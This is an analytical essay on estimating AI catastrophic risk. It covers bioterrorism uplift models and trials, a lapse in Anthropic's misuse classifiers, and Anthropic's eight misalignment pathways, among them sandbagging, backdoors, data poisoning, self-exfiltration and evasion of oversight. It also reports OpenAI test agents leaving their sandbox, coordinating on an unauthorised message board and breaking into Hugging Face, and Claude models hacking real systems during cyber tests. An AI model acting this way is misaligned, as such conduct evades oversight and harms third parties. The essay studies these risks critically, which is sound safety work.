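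Righetti also gets 0.15 per cent, but he reports 2,000 deaths. His figure differs because he runs a Monte Carlo simulation, as SaferAI does, and reports the median. Ninety per cent of his results lie between 146 and 35,000 deaths. If they follow a lognormal curve, a common choice for skewed quantities, their average is around 8,000. "Expected deaths" normally means the average, so a reader who reads 2,000 as the average will underestimate the risk in his model.

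### What happens when AI helps

Righetti then supposes that a future AI model has crossed two capability thresholds. In a randomised trial, it enables an extra 10 per cent of graduates to complete the laboratory work within three months. It also helps graduates write attack plans that a panel of judges rates satisfactory, with an average score of 7 out of 9. Teams with only the internet scored 3.5 in a 2023 study.

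He raises L for all three groups and doubles R for graduates and others, assuming more people will try if they expect to succeed.

| Group | L | R, per million | Could carry out the attack | Expected attacks per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PhDs | 40% | 0.3 | 39,000 | 0.0117 |
| Graduates | 11% | 0.06 | 572,000 | 0.0343 |
| Others | 1% | 0.02 | 520,000 | 0.0104 |
| **Total** | | | **1,131,000** | **0.0564** |

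The chance of an epidemic rises to about 1.1 per cent a year. Direct multiplication gives 28,000 expected deaths a year, while Righetti's median is 14,000. People with PhDs accounted for about three quarters of the expected attacks without AI, but only a fifth in this scenario.

The trial would directly measure only one of these changes, the rise in graduates' laboratory success from 1 to 11 per cent. On its own, that would raise the yearly chance of an epidemic from 0.15 to 0.47 per cent, about a third of the total increase. The rest comes from Righetti's assumptions that the AI would also help PhDs and people without degrees, and that it would encourage more attempts. These assumptions are plausible, but the trial would not test them.

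The planning test has even less effect on the result. Righetti leaves O unchanged because he assumes better plans would roughly cancel out the lower ability of the new people who get that far. Unless the analyst revised that assumption, the numbers in the table would be the same whether a model passed or failed the test.

In a further scenario, AI or other tools also help to identify a more dangerous virus. Righetti keeps the number of capable people the same but raises E to 30 per cent and D to 10 million, and his median estimate rises to 52,000 deaths a year. The attackers are still individuals and tiny groups, so the well-resourced team that Anthropic describes would need a separate model, with its own estimates of how many such teams exist and what they want.

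Six subject experts and five superforecasters (people with an excellent record of prediction) reviewed the model and made their own estimates. With AI, their median estimate of the chance of an epidemic rose from 0.1 to 0.6 per cent a year, and their median estimate of deaths rose from 2,000 to 8,000. These estimates are close to Righetti's, but the reviewers had read his draft first, which probably influenced their answers. Even so, some reviewers' ranges for the same factor didn't overlap.

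### Asking for the total

Righetti's critics could object, as SaferAI's critic did, that experts should estimate the total directly. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* summarises a 2025 study that took this approach, surveying 46 experts in biology and biosecurity, most with doctorates, and 22 leading generalist forecasters. They estimated the chance that humans would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, then revised it for 13 scenarios in which language models had reached a given level of ability by early 2026. They also considered the effect of safeguards.

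| Condition | Median expert's estimate for the year |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches the best of several teams of virologists in a test of solving laboratory problems | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make a working virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards | 0.4% |

Under the safeguards, developers keep their most advanced models off public download sites and protect them against jailbreaks (ways of getting round a model's refusals), and the law requires companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. The experts thought that together these measures would remove nearly all the added risk. The fall to 0.4 per cent is from 1.25 per cent, so it doesn't show how well the safeguards would work in the 1.5 per cent scenario.

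The 0.3 per cent and Righetti's 0.15 measure different things, so the first doesn't confirm the second. The institute's question covers larger epidemics and isn't limited to small groups. The estimates also aren't independent, because Righetti used answers from the same survey for several of his factors.

The more serious problem appeared when one of the conditions came true. Most participants expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030, but the institute found that OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025. Taken literally, the experts' answers implied that the risk was now five times the baseline. Yet when the institute asked a different panel almost the same question later that year, the median answer was again 0.3 per cent. The second panel may have been less worried, but the result also suggests that when people imagine a model passing a hard test, they picture one that is more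 dangerous overall than the model that eventually passes.

### What the trials measured

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a trial close to the one in Righetti's threshold. Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates the use of AI in biology, randomly assigned novices to use either the internet alone or the internet and several language models. The novices had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to attempt five laboratory tasks. The Frontier Model Forum was one of two funders. Each funder had a representative on the advisory board but no authority over the trial's design.

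*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports the results for the trial's 153 participants. About five of those with only the internet (6.6 per cent) completed all three core tasks, compared with about four of those who also had AI (5.2 per cent). The trial therefore found no sign of uplift, even though some of the models had their biological safeguards removed.

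This trial provides evidence about L, the laboratory success rate. Because the groups were small, a rough calculation shows that the result is consistent with AI raising the true success rate by up to about 7 percentage points. An increase of 10 points, as in Righetti's threshold, looks unlikely for those models and tasks. But eight weeks is too short to study people who would keep trying for a year. The organisers also supplied the laboratory and all the materials, so the trial provides no evidence about O. It doesn't measure R either, because none of the participants wanted to hurt anyone.

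Novices did far better with AI when the work was on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang et al., 2026) gave people up to 13 hours for difficult biological problems and found that those with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. Novices with models also beat experts on three of the four benchmarks that had expert scores. The models often did better still on their own, so the novices were not using them to their full potential. These results are evidence about the knowledge that goes into L. It would be a serious mistake to multiply L by 4.16, because Active Site's result suggests that in 2025 such knowledge did not yet translate into practical skill.

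The institute's second panel, of 77 forecasters and experts, tried to predict Active Site's results before their release. The median prediction was 12 per cent success without AI and 27 per cent with it. Virologists were the least accurate, predicting 30 and 40 per cent, and superforecasters the most accurate, predicting 8 and 16. Righetti and the institute both rely heavily on subject experts, which is a reason to treat their estimates of L with caution, although one trial isn't enough to show who forecasts best.

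After learning the results, most participants left their estimate of epidemic risk unchanged or lowered it, and the median fell from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent. Parry and colleagues also asked them to estimate the risk if, in a future trial, 25 per cent succeeded with AI and 5 per cent without it. The median was then 0.7 per cent, compared with the original 0.3. Righetti's formula gives a similar answer. If graduates become five times as likely to succeed in the laboratory and nothing else changes, the total risk rises by a factor of only 1.8, because PhDs accounted for most of the original risk.

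The trial used models from the summer of 2025, and much stronger ones have since replaced them. The second panel expected a success rate of only 7 per cent with AI if the trial were repeated in 2026. That may be too low, since the institute's first panel had underestimated how soon AI would match the virologists. A developer can't use the 2025 result to show that a current model gives no uplift.

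### The eleven-month gap

All of these estimates of AI's effect also depend on who can use a model without its safeguards. Anthropic uses classifiers, separate AI systems that check conversations and block help with biological weapons. In a report on 14 August 2026, Anthropic disclosed that these classifiers had not run from May 2025 to April 2026 on its human feedback platforms, where contractors talk to models and rate their answers for use in training.

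According to The Next Web, about 50,000 people, hired by outside companies, had this access and produced around 133 million exchanges. Many of those companies had no screening that could stop even people with basic training. Anthropic acknowledged that a would-be attacker could probably have got such a job.

Righetti's figures can show how this would change an estimate. Suppose that an AI model has crossed his two thresholds, and let s be the share of would-be attackers who get its full help. Then

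yearly chance of an epidemic = 0.15% + s × (1.1% − 0.15%)

An analyst who believes that the safeguards cover everyone sets s to zero and gets 0.15 per cent. If one attacker in 20 finds a way round them, the result rises by a third, to 0.20 per cent. If the safeguards don't work at all, it is 1.1 per cent.

The number of contractors is a poor guide to s, because an attacker who knew about the gap could apply for one of these jobs. If attackers got the jobs only by chance, the gap would hardly matter, since 50,000 people are about 0.02 per cent of the 220 million in Righetti's model. The estimate should instead depend on how many attackers would look for such a route and find it.

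Anthropic thinks it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk. It had Claude Sonnet 5 check every message people sent during the period, and the model flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of these, and all but 62 of the others came from exercises to test the models. Staff read the remaining 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. This is fairly good evidence that no disaster was under way, though it depends on Claude having flagged the right conversations. Active Site's trial also suggests that the models of mid-2025 would not have given an attacker much help in the laboratory.

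Anthropic nevertheless revised its February rating of the risk from its models, and now says that the risk at that time was low rather than "very low". The earlier report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface", so the mistake was a missing pathway (in a fault tree, a missing branch under an OR) rather than a bad estimate of how often the classifiers fail. More classifier tests would not have revealed it, because the classifiers were not running on those platforms.

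The setting that turned off the blocking also turned off the record of suspicious conversations, so the two defences were not independent. Nobody at Anthropic noticed for eleven months. Anthropic concluded that other gaps of this kind were more likely than it had thought. A few contractors had also used a separate flaw to reach models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, those models included Claude Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable models, running without the classifiers that block biological misuse.

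## Anthropic's risk report: eight pathways to harm from misaligned AI

Section 2 of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report covers AI models that do harm on their own initiative, without a human attacker, while working for a company or a government. There are no past disasters of this kind to count, and researchers can't measure the risk with a volunteer trial like the one Active Site ran for laboratory skills. Anthropic instead makes eight claims about its models and safeguards, attaches a strength such as "unlikely" to most of them, and derives an overall rating from them.

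### The threat and its pathways

In this threat model, which Anthropic calls "misalignment in high-stakes settings", an AI model tampers with the systems or decisions of the organisation using it. In its February report, Anthropic said it was prioritising cases in which an AI model makes a global catastrophe much more likely, for example by 50 per cent. An increase of that size would raise a 2 per cent chance of catastrophe to 3 per cent.

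The likelihood of harm depends partly on how people use the models. Anthropic considered this kind of harm very unlikely if models couldn't reliably do complex technical work and people reviewed everything the models did. It considered the harm "highly plausible" if models routinely did the work of senior technical staff with very little oversight, though the likelihood would still depend on the models' goals and on the monitoring.

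The August report has eight pathways:

1. Broad sandbagging on safety research, where a model does worse work than it could across many tasks
2. Targeted undermining of safety research, such as altering a particular result
3. Backdoors in computer code, which a future misaligned model could use
4. Poisoning the data that Anthropic uses to train future models
5. Self-exfiltration, where a model copies itself to outside computers and operates there
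6. A persistent rogue deployment, where a model keeps running inside Anthropic without permission
7. Undermining research at other large AI developers
8. Undermining decisions in major governments

Each pathway covers many scenarios. In an invented example of the second pathway, Anthropic asks a model to summarise 200 safety tests of its successor. The model leaves out six tests in which the successor deceived its users. Anthropic approves the successor, a government department adopts it, and it deceives officials during a crisis. The first model's omission caused no visible damage at the time, which is one reason this kind of harm is hard to estimate.

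### What counts as misalignment

Anthropic defines misalignment as a property of a single computation that a model performs in a particular context. A computation is misaligned if it can influence what the model produces and a reasonable person who fully understood it would consider it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to the model's constitution. The constitution is the document in which Anthropic describes how the model should behave. The misalignment doesn't have to be visible, so internal scheming counts even if the model then gives a harmless answer.

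This definition leaves out honest mistakes. The February threat model included them by covering models that alter safety research "either inadvertently or due to its pursuit of dangerous goals", but the August version drops those words. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a long commentary on the August document, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects that an AI pursuing its own ends can do great harm incidentally. He also relays the researcher Nate Soares's point that a model could carelessly start other AI agents or train a new model, and these could be misaligned even if the first model was not.

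Anthropic can reasonably treat carelessness as a separate problem, because it may need different tests and safeguards. But the February and August ratings don't cover quite the same danger. The narrower definition in August would, if anything, make that rating lower.

### How the case has changed since 2025

Anthropic has rated this risk several times, including in its October 2025 pilot report (Anthropic, 2025) and later in the February risk report, an April update for Claude Mythos Preview and the August report.

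| Report | Main models | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Very low, but not completely negligible |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Very low but not negligible |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than for previous models |
| August 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 and the unreleased "Model 2" | Low |

The February and August reports list the same eight pathways in the same order, although Anthropic replaced "sabotage" with "undermining" in three of the names. February's list ended with a short discussion of "other pathways". In August, Anthropic turned this discussion into a separate claim that its threat modelling is sufficient.

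The argument for low risk changed much more. In the pilot, Anthropic estimated how strongly various factors reduced the risk from each pathway. It also claimed more generally that Claude Opus 4 was unreliable at complex tasks requiring more than tens of minutes of independent work, couldn't reliably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks, and was unlikely to have dangerous goals that persisted across conversations.

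The argument relied heavily on the claim about unreliability, because a model that can't finish a long project can hardly carry out a long plot. In February, Anthropic still listed limited ability at long software tasks as evidence, although by then Claude Opus 4.6 could do many tasks that would take a specialist hours. General unreliability is not one of the eight main claims in August, but Anthropic supports one of them with a related argument, that current models could not get enough steps right to cause a catastrophe by the listed routes.

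The August case therefore depends more on a specific weakness, which is that models are bad at acting secretly. This makes it less secure than the 2025 case, because it is easy to see when a model fails to finish its work, but a model that was good at secrecy might look the same as one that had done nothing in secret.

### Splitting up the expected harm

Anthropic starts from the total catastrophic harm it should expect from misaligned computations in its models, after safeguards have prevented what they can. It splits this total into three parts:

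total expected harm = harm through the listed pathways + harm through unlisted pathways + harm from deliberately engineered misalignment

Misalignment is engineered if a person or an AI put it there on purpose, for instance by tampering with training data. Otherwise it is "naturally emerging", and the first two parts cover only this kind. Anthropic then splits the harm through the listed pathways again:

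harm through the listed pathways = known misalignment + unknown context-dependent misalignment + unknown pervasive misalignment

Misalignment is *known* if Anthropic has reason to think it probably exists. It is *pervasive* if it appears across a broad range of situations, so training or testing should reveal it, and *context-dependent* if it appears only in situations narrow enough for the tests to miss. The two unknown categories include only severe misalignment, which could contribute to one of the eight pathways.

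Each of the three terms is a product:

expected harm = probability that the misalignment exists × harm if it does × share of that harm that safeguards fail to prevent

Mowshowitz points out that these equations are true by definition, just as a household's spending equals its spending on food plus its spending on everything else. The numbers have to be estimated separately. The equations are still useful because the categories don't overlap, so the sum counts nothing twice, and because a critic can see which factor each claim is meant to lower.

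| Type of misalignment | Probability that it exists | Harm if it exists | Share not prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High, because Anthropic has seen it | Low (Claim 2) | Low (Claim 5) |
| Unknown, context-dependent | Low when multiplied by harm (Claim 4) | Included on the left | Low (Claim 5) |
| Unknown, pervasive | Very low (Claim 3) | No estimate | Somewhat low (Claim 6) |

Claim 7 is that the threat modelling is sufficient, so little risk comes from unlisted pathways. Claim 8 is that the risk from engineered misalignment is low. Claim 1, that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, isn't in the table because it is a premise for most of the other claims and doesn't set any one factor.

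### How strong the separate claims are

Claim 2 concerns misbehaviour that Anthropic has already observed. Anthropic argues that its models misbehave because they try too hard to complete a task, rather than because they have some further aim. That is plausible, but the evidence was incomplete in August because Anthropic had not yet reviewed the transcripts of tests in which Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people. It later reviewed them in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

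The assessment of unknown pervasive misalignment depends almost entirely on Claim 3. Anthropic doesn't estimate how much harm this kind would do, and says only that safeguards are "somewhat likely" to mitigate the harm. Mowshowitz thinks even that is too optimistic, because unknown misalignment has by definition escaped detection, and people can't easily mitigate what they haven't detected.

Anthropic supports Claim 3 with four arguments of its own:

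- Experience with earlier models suggests that this kind of misalignment is "unlikely".
- When researchers deliberately trained models to be misaligned, the bad behaviour was not subtle. This makes it "somewhat unlikely" that the new models are misaligned without anyone knowing.
- The training processes for the new models are "somewhat unlikely" to have produced it.
- The alignment assessment, a set of tests for bad behaviour and bad motives, makes it "unlikely".

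Together these arguments are supposed to make misalignment "very unlikely". This is a legitimate way to reason if the arguments are independent. If each one halved the odds of misalignment, four independent arguments would reduce the odds to a sixteenth, but four descriptions of the same evidence would only halve them.

The truth is probably somewhere between the two. The argument from earlier models assumes that Anthropic would have noticed if one of them had been badly misaligned, and the argument from the alignment assessment assumes the same about the new models. Both assumptions could fail for the same reason. Anthropic also became less confident in the argument from deliberate training after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July.

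Anthropic makes Claim 4, about context-dependent misalignment, with less confidence than Claim 3. Mowshowitz doubts that the two categories are as different as Anthropic needs them to be. A model that is misaligned only when it has a chance to gain a lot of power, for example, would behave well almost all the time and still be very dangerous.

Claim 5 includes an argument from repetition. For most threats that people could reverse, Anthropic expects that a misaligned model would have to make several harmful attempts, that many would happen where it was monitoring, that it would notice at least one, and that it would then act in time. If each attempt has a 20 per cent chance of being noticed and the attempts are independent, the chance of noticing at least one in ten is

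1 − (1 − 0.2)¹⁰ = 0.89

This is encouraging, but it has two limits. If whatever hides one attempt also hides the others, the chance of noticing any of the ten stays at 20 per cent. Repetition also doesn't help if a single success does permanent damage. Anthropic accepts this and makes a separate argument for irreversible threats, which it expects to be mainly self-exfiltration or a rogue deployment. Mowshowitz is unconvinced that Anthropic could reliably stop future models from copying themselves out of its systems, or could limit the damage afterwards.

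Anthropic argues separately that sandbagging is unlikely to cause a catastrophe by itself and that people would have a chance of catching it. Mowshowitz agrees that people would probably discover deliberate sandbagging over time, but is less sure about a model that works badly because it lacks motivation.

### How much rests on Claim 1

Anthropic uses "covert capabilities" to mean a model's ability to deliberately undermine the oversight people use to evaluate and control it. The evidence for Claim 1 is that the models do badly in tests of several skills this would require, such as reasoning without writing their thoughts down and disguising their actions.

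Anthropic has found no sign of severe misalignment in its models. How reassuring this is depends on how likely Anthropic would be to detect such misalignment if it existed.

As a hypothetical example, suppose that 100 of 1,000 AI models are severely misaligned. If none of them has strong covert capabilities, and the tests find 90 per cent of the misaligned models with no false alarms, then 910 models pass. Ten of these are misaligned, so passing the tests reduces the chance that a model is severely misaligned from 10 per cent to about 1.1 per cent.

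Now suppose that a fifth of the models, aligned and misaligned alike, have strong covert capabilities, and that the tests never catch a misaligned model that has them. Of the 100 misaligned models, 20 have these capabilities and all 20 pass. The tests catch 72 of the other 80, so eight more pass.

| | Misaligned models that pass | All models that pass | Share misaligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| No model has strong covert capabilities | 10 | 910 | 1.1% |
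| One model in five has them | 28 | 928 | 3.0% |
| The same, with tests that catch every other misaligned model | 20 | 920 | 2.2% |

The last row is the most important because it shows that the risk would not fall below 2.2 per cent even if Anthropic's tests caught every misaligned model that can't hide. To reduce it further, Anthropic would need better evidence about covert capabilities. Good results on ordinary tests also raise the share of remaining misaligned models that can hide, in this example from a fifth to more than two thirds.

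The effect on expected harm is even larger, because Claim 5 also depends on Claim 1. Suppose that safeguards prevent 90 per cent of the harm from misaligned models that can't hide, but only 10 per cent of the harm from those that can. If no misaligned model can hide, the expected harm from a model that passes is 0.11 per cent of the harm an unrestrained misaligned model would do. If one in five can hide, it is 2.0 per cent, or about 18 times as much. The ability to hide raises both the probability that a model that passes is misaligned and the share of harm that safeguards fail to prevent, much as one small budget weakened the filter, the monitoring and the backups at the hospital.

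Anthropic admits most of this. It says that many of its other claims would fail if Claim 1 were false, and the first limitation it lists is that models might have stronger covert capabilities than it believes. But it gives the strength of Claim 1 only as "unlikely", so readers can't tell whether it means one chance in five or one in a hundred, which would make a large difference to the result in this example.

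Mowshowitz thinks Claim 1 is probably true for now but will become less so. He has doubts about the evidence because most of it comes from tests, which a model with strong covert capabilities might recognise. Anthropic also discloses in the report that some of its training exposed models' written reasoning to grading. If a model learns to write reasoning that graders like, that reasoning may show less about what the model is doing.

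Mowshowitz also asks whether Anthropic would notice a problem in its own records. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company learned only from a later search that Claude models had broken into real systems during cyber tests. This is evidence against the assumption that Anthropic will notice whatever its models don't hide. It doesn't refute Claim 1, because nobody has suggested that the models hid anything in those cases.

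### Is the list of pathways sufficient?

Claim 7 has to cover every harmful pathway that Anthropic didn't list. In Kaplan and Garrick's scheme, this is the residual category, for scenarios that nobody has thought of. Anthropic argues briefly that it thought carefully about how misalignment could lead to catastrophe, found these eight pathways, and believes that for each one the harm is unlikely or safeguards would probably prevent it.

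Mowshowitz thinks the list is useful, but that preparing for eight listed dangers teaches a company little about how it would handle a ninth. In machine learning, researchers test a model on problems it didn't see in training, because a good score on familiar problems may only mean that it memorised the answers. Mowshowitz applies the same rule to the pathways. They would be good evidence about unlisted dangers only if Anthropic had designed its safeguards without these pathways in mind and the safeguards had still worked against them.

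This objection is strong, but the list still has some value because some safeguards would also work against pathways that aren't on it. For example, good security on the computers that hold a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) would help against any plan that requires copying the weights. Anthropic could make a better case for Claim 7 by separating these general safeguards from those that work only against a listed pathway.

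It could also test the list directly, for example by asking several teams that had never seen the eight pathways to write their own lists. Claim 7 would be more credible if the teams kept producing the same eight. If every team found a serious new one, readers would have some idea of how many were still missing.

The August report shows that Anthropic, in its work on biological weapons, overlooked for months that something could go wrong on its human feedback platforms. That threat model is simpler than the one for misaligned AI, and Anthropic still missed a route to harm in its own operations, so it can't be very sure that it has listed every way a capable AI could cause trouble.

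Claim 7 also matters for the listed pathways. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic refers back to it when arguing that irreversible harm would mainly be self-exfiltration or a rogue deployment. If there are other kinds of irreversible harm, the argument for Claim 5 is also incomplete.

For Claim 8, Anthropic argues that a capable hidden flaw would be difficult to engineer without detection, and that few people with the means would want a catastrophe. The problem is that the second reason depends on an estimate of motive, like the number of would-be attackers in Righetti's model of bioterrorism, which was the factor in that model with the weakest evidence.

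### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic reasons that its claims imply a very low risk from the listed pathways. It nevertheless rated the risk "low", out of what it calls an abundance of caution, because its uncertainty had increased. It thinks the evidence could still plausibly support the old rating. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying it was less confident in its assessment of Model 2 than it had been in earlier reports, because its most concrete task-based tests no longer captured improvements in capability.

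Greater uncertainty can justify raising a risk rating, even without bad news, if the rating measures expected harm. Suppose one analyst is sure that the chance of a catastrophe is 1 in 1,000, while a second thinks it equally likely that the chance is 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100. The second analyst's two values are ten times lower and ten times higher than the first analyst's estimate, but their average is about 1 in 200, five times that estimate.

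Mowshowitz agrees with the new rating and adds that Claim 8 would have required it anyway. The total risk is a sum, so it can't be smaller than any of its parts. If the risk from engineered misalignment is "low" rather than "very low", the total is at least "low", however good the argument about the listed pathways is. This discrepancy would have been hard to see without the decomposition.

The ratings are still hard to compare, because Anthropic doesn't give a probability range for each one. In February it also used "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty" for new biological and chemical weapons. Readers can't tell whether the August rating for misalignment means the same amount of risk, or how much higher it is than April's "very low, but higher than for previous models".

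The rating also covers only the models Anthropic had on 15 July, when the report's coverage ends. It includes what those models might do to corrupt their successors, but not what the successors might do for other reasons. Model 2 was already somewhat more capable than Claude Mythos 5. Mowshowitz reports scores of 50.3 per cent for Mythos 5 and 62.8 per cent for Model 2 on a measure of how far a model could substitute for Anthropic's own researchers. Anthropic had no plans to release Model 2, but it could still pose a risk because six of the eight pathways can begin with a model that the company uses only internally.

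### What METR could check

METR has reviewed Anthropic's case several times. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic provided redacted and unredacted drafts and other material, and METR agreed that the risk was low. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covers a separate February report on Claude Opus 4.6, for which Anthropic again shared an unredacted text and other material. METR found that Anthropic had generally presented its evidence clearly, but that more analysis would help in some places.

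The review of the August section was more limited. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which METR published on 20 October. They describe the review as relatively lightweight. They started it before Anthropic announced new arrangements that give independent evaluators more access.

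Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but it made no redactions. In response to Anthropic's comments, METR made minor changes to the wording and some improvements to method, but didn't change any of its conclusions. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, writes that METR questioned the report's methodology but affirmed that the risk is low.

These two judgements are compatible, because a conclusion can be right even if the argument for it is weak. Someone might agree that the risk from the July models was low because they were not yet capable enough, without accepting that Anthropic's eight claims prove it. The difference will matter for later models, since a conclusion that depends mainly on limited capability will no longer hold as capability grows, whereas a sound argument about safeguards could still apply.

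Reviewers who see only the document can check whether its conclusions follow from its premises, but not whether Anthropic left out an unfavorable test result or whether the models are as bad at secrecy as it says. This kind of review is weakest on Claim 1, the claim that most needs checking, because it is a factual claim about the models.

METR had more access for a later review of a different threat model, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November. Anthropic shared a private version of the report and a large amount of other unpublished data. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. METR also had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether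 its findings depended on the redacted material.

Outside review still happens largely on Anthropic's terms. Mowshowitz notes that the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has a role in its governance, had the power to request an external review of the August report but had not done so. Management would find it harder to limit a review commissioned by the trust.

### Risk models and safety cases

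The August section is a risk model in the strict sense, because it combines pathways with estimates in words. It also works as a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Someone building a risk model asks what could go wrong and how much harm to expect, with no particular answer to defend, while someone writing a safety case starts with the conclusion that the system is safe enough and assembles claims and evidence to support it.

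Nancy Leveson, the MIT engineer who developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis, thinks safety engineers should instead try to show that a system is *unsafe*, because that makes them look for accidents nobody has considered. She argues that people whose task is to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is, and to stop once the argument seems complete. Touzet and colleagues have a similar concern that an AI safety case can fail because of a scenario it leaves out, even if it is persuasive about every scenario it covers.

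The standard example is the Nimrod, a British military aircraft. One caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, and all 14 people on board died. The official inquiry found that the people who prepared the aircraft's safety case had generally assumed it was safe because it had flown for decades, so the document became a record of that belief.

Some of the August report fits this criticism. In Claim 7, Anthropic vouches for the completeness of its own list. Mowshowitz observes that Anthropic concedes versions of several objections but leaves its conclusions unchanged. One would expect this if Anthropic had already settled on the answer and treated objections as qualifications to add.

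Defenders of safety cases reply that every developer relies on some argument that its models are safe, and that it is better to have the argument in writing, where critics can attack it. Because Anthropic set out its claims separately in the August report, outsiders could see that Claim 1 supports most of the others and that Claim 8 prevents an overall rating of "very low". A bare statement that the company had tested its models and found little risk would have been much harder to criticise.

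The defence works well for weaknesses in the claims a company has made, but less well for scenarios it has left out, because critics have no written claim about them to dispute. The Nimrod's safety case was also in writing, and nobody challenged it effectively before the crash.

A developer can get most of the benefits of both approaches by having separate teams argue each side. One team would argue that the model is safe. A second, with the same access to data and no responsibility for releasing the model, would make the best case that it isn't, including pathways the first team left out. Anthropic has taken some steps in this direction. Its internal Stress-Testing Team commented on the pilot, and the August report includes a review by Claude, which raised a concern that training might have made the alignment assessment less reliable.

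Claude is a strange choice of critic for this argument. Its comments are useful in the same way as any careful reader's if Claim 1 is true, but if the claim is false, Claude is the kind of model Anthropic should be worried about. Outside reviewers don't have that problem, though they need enough access to look for evidence that Anthropic hasn't included.

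## OpenAI's criteria for tracked risks and the 2026 Hugging Face break-in

Anthropic wrote a list of eight pathways and then had to argue that the list was sufficient. OpenAI has published criteria for deciding which risks belong on its list. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Outsiders can now compare the risks OpenAI had chosen to track with a real incident.

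### The five criteria

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers only severe harm, meaning that thousands of people die or are gravely injured, or that the economic damage reaches hundreds of billions of dollars. A ransomware attack on one hospital would fall far short of this, but one that disabled hospitals across a country might not.

OpenAI tracks a capability if the risk it creates meets all five of these criteria:

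1. **Plausible.** There is an identifiable causal pathway from the capability to a severe harm.
2. **Measurable.** OpenAI can find or build tests that closely track the potential for that harm.
3. **Severe.** A plausible threat model ends in severe harm as defined above.
4. **Net new.** Without frontier AI, existing tools (those of 2021, for example) could not produce the same outcome at that scale, at that cost or for that kind of attacker.
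5. **Instantaneous or irremediable.** People feel the harm immediately, or it becomes inevitable because nobody has a feasible remedy.

Three *tracked categories* met the criteria in April 2025: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has two thresholds. A model reaches "High" if it significantly increases an existing kind of risk, and "Critical" if it creates a new kind with no ready precedent. OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards before it deploys a "High" model. For a "Critical" model, it must also have them during development.

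*Research categories* are capabilities that could contribute to severe harm but don't meet all the criteria. OpenAI studies them and works on their threat models, but hasn't set "High" and "Critical" thresholds for them. The five categories are acting for long periods without human direction, deliberately distorting test results, surviving and replicating independently, undermining safeguards, and helping to make nuclear or radiological weapons.

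Unlike the other criteria, measurability depends on the state of testing as well as on the danger. OpenAI moved nuclear weapons to the research list partly because nobody can fully study their development outside a classified setting. That is a sensible reason not to set a threshold, but it doesn't reduce the risk.

The table applies the criteria to one risk that OpenAI tracks and one that it dropped in 2025. The entries are illustrative.

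| Criterion | Helping novices make a known biological weapon | Mass political persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | Yes. The model supplies knowledge that novices lack | Probably. Cheap, personalised propaganda could help to start a violent conflict |
| Measurable | Yes. OpenAI tests models on five stages of making a weapon | Partly. Researchers can measure changes of opinion, but not the violence that might follow |
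| Severe | Yes. An epidemic could kill thousands | Only if the persuasion leads to something else, such as a war |
| Net new | Yes, if novices could not have done it with the tools of 2021 | Unclear. Propaganda is old, but AI makes it cheaper |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | Yes. Nobody can recall a virus | Probably not. Opinions usually change slowly, and opponents can respond |

OpenAI says that persuasion doesn't fit the criteria and that many of its dangers need solutions from society as a whole. Outside the framework, it still bans the use of its products for political manipulation and investigates influence operations. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Mowshowitz writes that the last criterion was the only technical reason he could find for the exclusion. He objects that the whole point of such a framework is to evaluate risks long before they become problems. He has a point,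 since a slow harm can be as large as a sudden one, and people can only correct it if they notice it in time.

### What happened in July 2026

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. It had switched off some of the usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and it ran each agent in a sandbox (an isolated computing environment). The attack on Hugging Face followed between 8 and 13 July.

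OpenAI invited two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to investigate. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and intended them to have no contact with one another. About 1,200 of them found a way to use an unauthorised message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 went on to join the attack. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents gained control of parts of Hugging Face's production systems and downloaded four private code repositories.

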